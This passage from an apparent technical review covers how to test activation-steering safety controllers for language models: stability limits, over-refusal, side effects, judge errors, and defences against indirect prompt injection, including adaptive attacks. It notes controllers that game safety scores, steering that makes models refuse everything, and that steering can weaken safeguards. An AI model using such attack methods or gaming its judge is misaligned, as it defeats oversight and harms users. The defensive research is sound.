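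The results with disturbances are less reassuring. A disturbance of 0.10 is less than half a percent of the filter's root-mean-square input in undisturbed runs, yet it caused 18% of runs to cross the boundary and 42% to break the margin. At 0.20, the advantage over the earlier filter is about five runs out of 40, which could be chance. The theory includes a disturbance limit below which the margin should hold, but the simulation does not confirm that limit.

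That limit also applies only to disturbances that enter through the controller's own channel, such as an inaccurately applied push. Model mismatch changes how the tokens move by themselves, and Singh and colleagues give only a sketch for that case, not a theorem. They state that they do not model separate layers, finite precision, causal masking or the random choice of tokens, and that their guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

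Causal masking, which prevents a token from attending to later ones, is probably the least serious omission. The 2025 paper reports that its results hold with or without the mask, which is plausible because the last token has no later tokens for the mask to hide. Leaving out the separate layers matters more, since a condition that is safe in continuous time can fail over a single large step.

### A checklist for stability claims

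1. **Which clock?** A bound over layers starts again with each token. If every pass stays within its bound with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, all 200 passes of an answer do so with a probability of only 82%.
2. **Which state?** Look for the variable inside the norm or the Lyapunov function. It may be an average over training prompts or a single direction, and the rest of the activations can then drift without violating the theorem.
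3. **Which score?** A proof about a classifier's output is only as useful as the classifier. Test it on activations that the controller has already changed, since those are the ones it will judge.
4. **Which inputs?** Check that the controller in the theorem is the one in the experiments. Then compare the inputs that the proof needs with the largest push the model can absorb and still write coherent text.
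5. **How large a disturbance?** Measure the gap between the predicted and actual next state on real prompts, including jailbreaks, and compare it with the limit in the theorem. A limit for errors in the push says nothing about errors in the model of the network.
6. **What happens outside the certified region?** The system should detect that it has left the region and switch to a fallback, such as ending the answer. Otherwise the guarantee can lapse during an attack without the operator noticing.

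## Testing a steered generator

A stability proof doesn't show how often the finished system produces harm or how much worse it serves ordinary users, so both have to be tested. The tester should set aside prompts that are not used in tuning, because a controller may do well on the tuning prompts partly by luck. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, reports that one version of his steering defence won every comparison on the tuning prompts, but its advantage reversed on the test set.

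### Four curves against strength

The basic test is a sweep, which runs the same prompts at several steering strengths and plots harm, over-refusal, capability and fluency at each one. Looking at harm alone can be misleading. In BarrierSteer's sweep, the strongest setting stopped nearly all attacks but raised over-refusal to 77%.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found, for each behaviour they steered, the range of strengths over which the text did not degenerate. They then generated four answers per prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. A safety test should do the same and also include a strength just beyond the range, to show how close the chosen setting is to making the text degenerate.

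Stronger steering may not give more control. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for each of 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. With every steering method, increasing the strength made the answers fit the user's request less well. When they steered earlier layers, the concept became more prominent as strength increased, then less prominent.

Accuracy on MMLU can hide early damage from steering, so *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) records the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. If steering lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.6 on one question, accuracy stays the same because that option is still the most likely, but the average falls.

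An agent can over-refuse by doing nothing. Russinovich rejects any setting that makes the agent fail to act more often than it did without the defence. He also gives a confidence interval with each result, which matters for small tests. If none of 52 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6.9% at 95% confidence.

### Comparing methods at equal quality

Two steering methods can be compared fairly only at strengths that damage the output by similar amounts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered models towards traits such as flattery and scored both the trait and the coherence of the text out of 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, the usual steering vector, a difference between average activations, gave a trait score of 75 and a coherence score of 80. Prompting gave a trait score of 72 with more coherent text. When they weakened the vector until its text was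 as coherent as the prompted text, its trait score fell to 35.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared two controllers under the same limit on capability loss. DSAS scales its push on the activations by how undesirable the current text seems. GAPS adds a test for each number in the activations and pushes that number only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. On Gemma-3-4B, toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone and to 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together.

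Defences for agents need the same comparison. Russinovich studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The defence, CounterSteer, subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of all retrieved text, so it is an open-loop controller. The table shows results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed as a share of the number the undefended model completed.

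| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2, a filter | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| AGRI, which intervenes when a probe detects an attack | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 0% | 10.9% |

The defence that works best against attacks also leaves the agent almost useless. An operator who can give up at most an eighth of ordinary tasks can choose only from the defences in the first four rows.

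### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

A controller is hard to justify if a written instruction works better. Wu and colleagues asked each method to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They chose each method's best strength using half of the requests and computed its score on the other half.

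| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's controller (2026) | 0.87 | 1.12 |

These scores are for steering at layer 20, except that the last row's controller acts at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte built that controller after comparing a model's activations with and without a steering instruction. They found that the instruction changes the activations of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The controller learns to imitate this pattern, using the current activations to set the strength of each intervention. On the smaller model, it scored higher than prompting, but its answers were noticeably less relevant.

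The weak result for sparse autoencoders may also be partly due to the setup. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features more carefully and came close to the score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Testers should tune competing methods as much as their own.

Whether steering beats prompting depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a steering method that beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, but prompting did better on the AxBench concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering could match prompting for the broadest goals but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures,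 which requires knowledge. Coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

Steering therefore seems better suited to making a model less hostile than to making it refuse one kind of chemistry question while answering another. None of these comparisons measured resistance to attack, a known weakness of prompting. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out that a user's text can override an instruction in the prompt but can't directly change a vector that the operator adds inside the network. The text can still change the activations that the vector acts on, so this advantage of steering also needs testing.

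The tester should also try prompting and steering together. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, prompting alone achieved 86% compliance on Gemma-2-9B, and the best steering method achieved 72%. Prompting combined with one of Heyman and Vandeputte's simpler controllers reached 93%, with almost no loss of coherence. The combination also beat prompting alone on the three smaller models, but it made the text less coherent.

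### Reliability and side effects

Steering can improve results on average but do nothing or backfire on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is less reliable when the activation differences within pairs of training examples point in many directions, and when the activations of the two groups of examples overlap. A designer can check for both problems before generating any text, using data already collected to compute the vector.

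Steering also changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours while steering about 50 of them one at a time, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour significantly affected 22 to 33 others on average. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering with random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and short ones.

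A common shortcut for predicting whether steering will affect refusals is to check whether the steering vector points in a similar direction to the model's refusal vector. In Ong and colleagues' tests, low similarity did not guarantee that steering would leave refusals unchanged. One reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it cannot predict this asymmetry.

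Their own forecast passes the vector through a map of the later layers, learned from unsteered text. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. This is accurate enough to help choose what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects across nine areas of safety on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning hardly changed, while social behaviour, such as flattering the user, worsened most. Steering against false statements shifted one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering against contradictions of the supplied text made the model more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests, even though the controller acted only on prompts that resembled its target. Such conditional steering usually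 reduced side effects but did not remove them.

A tester should measure refusal of harmful requests even when the controller has another purpose. Siu and colleagues left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

### Unfamiliar prompts and long outputs

A test set that resembles the tuning set mostly measures how well the model remembers its tuning examples. For Gemma-4-31B, Russinovich tested with documents, attack wordings and framing templates that were all withheld from tuning. The success rate of attacks meant to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice fell from 86.5% to zero. For attacks meant to change a value in a legitimate call, such as a payment amount, it fell from 96.2% to 3.8%. In another of his test sets, 12 of the 52 attacks matched a tuning template except for capitalization or a single space. He found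 no sign that this had improved the results, but testers should search for near-copies before testing.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares several forms of the same direct harmful request, including some in Chinese and some in a mixture of languages, and concludes that testing one standard wording understates the risk.

A controller is more likely to fail on long outputs because the small risks at each token add up. AxBench capped every answer at 128 tokens, so its rankings may not hold for essays or long programs.

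Cutting answers short can also make a system look safer than it is. Russinovich notes that an automatic check of the outcome cannot distinguish a refusal from an attack that ran out of tokens before it finished, so he abandoned a default limit of 768 tokens per turn and used at least 4,096 in his main agent tests. Testers should report unfinished answers separately.

### Delay

Speed tests should measure the time until the first token, the time for each later token, and the memory used. CounterSteer acts only while the model reads retrieved text, and its delay was too small for Russinovich to detect. Activation-LQR reduced Llama-3-8B's speed by about a quarter. If a controller acts only after an alarm, tests should time the requests that trigger the alarm separately, because those requests can be slow even when the average is fast.

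Large models add another difficulty because they run on several processors at once. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) steered models with up to 70 billion parameters on four graphics cards, without extra passes through the network. However, the caption of their table comparing speeds across models still contains an instruction to replace dummy values, so those figures can't be used to estimate any delay from steering.

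### Attackers who know the defence

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in security research, in which defences that resist a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers optimise against them. The ranking of defences can also change. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), one of two training methods protected gpt-oss-20b better against fixed attacks but did worse against an attacker trained on each defended model, letting through 57% of attacks compared with 37% for the other method.

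Russinovich tested CounterSteer against attackers with increasing amounts of knowledge. One program repeatedly rewrote its attack based on the defended agent's responses. It succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% against CounterSteer. The PromptGuard-2 filter, which had more than halved the success of fixed attacks, gave almost no protection against this program. In a separate test, an attacker with the exact steering vector succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

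The main weakness appeared when an attacker could try many wordings against each of 18 examples. Attempts to make the agent call a different tool succeeded in 3 examples, but attempts to change a value in a legitimate call succeeded in 13. With SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, the second kind of attack succeeded in 1 example.

Russinovich traced the difference to where the model makes the decision. His probes could predict a changed value only once the model began to write it, so steering the tokens of the retrieved text may act in the wrong place. Steering the tokens the model was writing did not remove the problem either. Fine-tuning is the better defence against this attack.

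### Errors of the automatic judge

Nearly all of these results depend on software that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. The crudest method is a keyword search. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model did much better, scoring 0.86 for agreement with a human annotator, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

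Other judges do less well. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that a judge overlooked subtle harm in 26 of 270 answers. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe answers. The miss rate it gives, 9.6%, is a share of all the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) states that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice and often contradict one another.

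False alarms matter most when harm is rare. *SARSteer* (2025), a steering study on models that accept audio, includes a human check of 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. If $\pi$ is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge reports

$$m = s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

where $s = 0.98$ is the share of unsafe answers it catches and $f = 0.14$ is the share of safe answers it flags. Two controllers with true harm rates of 1% and 5% would score about 14.5% and 18%, so a fivefold difference would look minor. All 43 false alarms were refusals followed by a harmless explanation. A controller that made the model explain its refusals could therefore look worse than one that made it curt.

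The correction works only if $s$ and $f$ stay the same, and they may not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, produced by five kinds of attack on four models. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the model, and was on average only slightly better than chance. Sometimes nearly all the judges gave the same wrong label, so a vote among judges is not a reliable fix.

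That result applies to hard cases, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the answers (22%) were truly harmful, although the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round. Harmless answers flagged as harmful most inflate the success rates of attacks that generate thousands of answers, because a single false alarm counts as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

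For each method and each attack, a tester should have people label a random sample of answers, including ones that the judge passed as safe. Steering changes the style of the text, so a judge that is accurate on unsteered answers may be less accurate on steered ones.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or phrases | The push is too strong | Reduce the strength |
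| Swings between compliance and refusal | The gain is too high, or the measurement is late | Lower the gain and time the swings |
| Harmless answers to some other question | The measured direction is not the behaviour | Compare with a random vector of the same length |
| A good safety score on harmful text | The controller is satisfying the score, not the aim | Use a different judge and human labels |

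*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) gives an early example of repetition in steered GPT-2 output. Weak steering left the sentence "the taste is excellent!" unchanged, while stronger steering produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter". Perplexity can miss this fault because a loop is easy to predict, so the share of distinct word pairs is a better check.

Feedback causes these swings. In the earlier system $e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + 0.1 - u_k$, a proportional controller that uses the current error is stable up to a gain of 1.8. The limit falls to 1.0 if the measurement arrives one step late and to 0.68 if it arrives two steps late. The length of a swing helps identify the cause. At the stability limit, a full swing takes 2 steps with no delay, about 5 with a one-step delay, and 8 or 9 with a two-step delay.

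A controller can produce off-topic answers even when its sensor works well, because a direction that detects a behaviour may not cause it. In AxBench, the difference between average activations was the best detector of concepts but scored only 0.24 out of 2 for steering. Russinovich found two directions that separated attacks cleanly from ordinary text, but steering along them had no useful effect. If a random vector of the same length lowers harm just as much, the controller is probably only disrupting the model.

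The most dangerous test result is harmful text that gets a good score, because the controller's own readings look normal. This is also the most likely result when the same classifier both steers the generator and judges its output.

### Access, model size and deployment

The same controllers can also weaken a model's safeguards, so operators must protect access to activations as carefully as access to the weights.

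Most of this evidence comes from small models. AxBench and *SteeringSafety* test models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Ong and colleagues test models of up to 12 billion. CounterSteer tests five open-weight models from 8 to about 106 billion parameters. Size alone did not weaken the defence there, since the largest model kept all of its ordinary performance in the main agent test while successful attacks fell from 22% to 6%. But the five models also differ in design and training, so the results do not show a trend with size.

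Russinovich works at Microsoft and calls his final settings "deployed", but his results come from benchmarks, not a product. Experiments on open-weight models cannot show whether the leading companies steer their commercial systems this way. A company could do so without announcing it, and outsiders who see only the text would struggle to tell.
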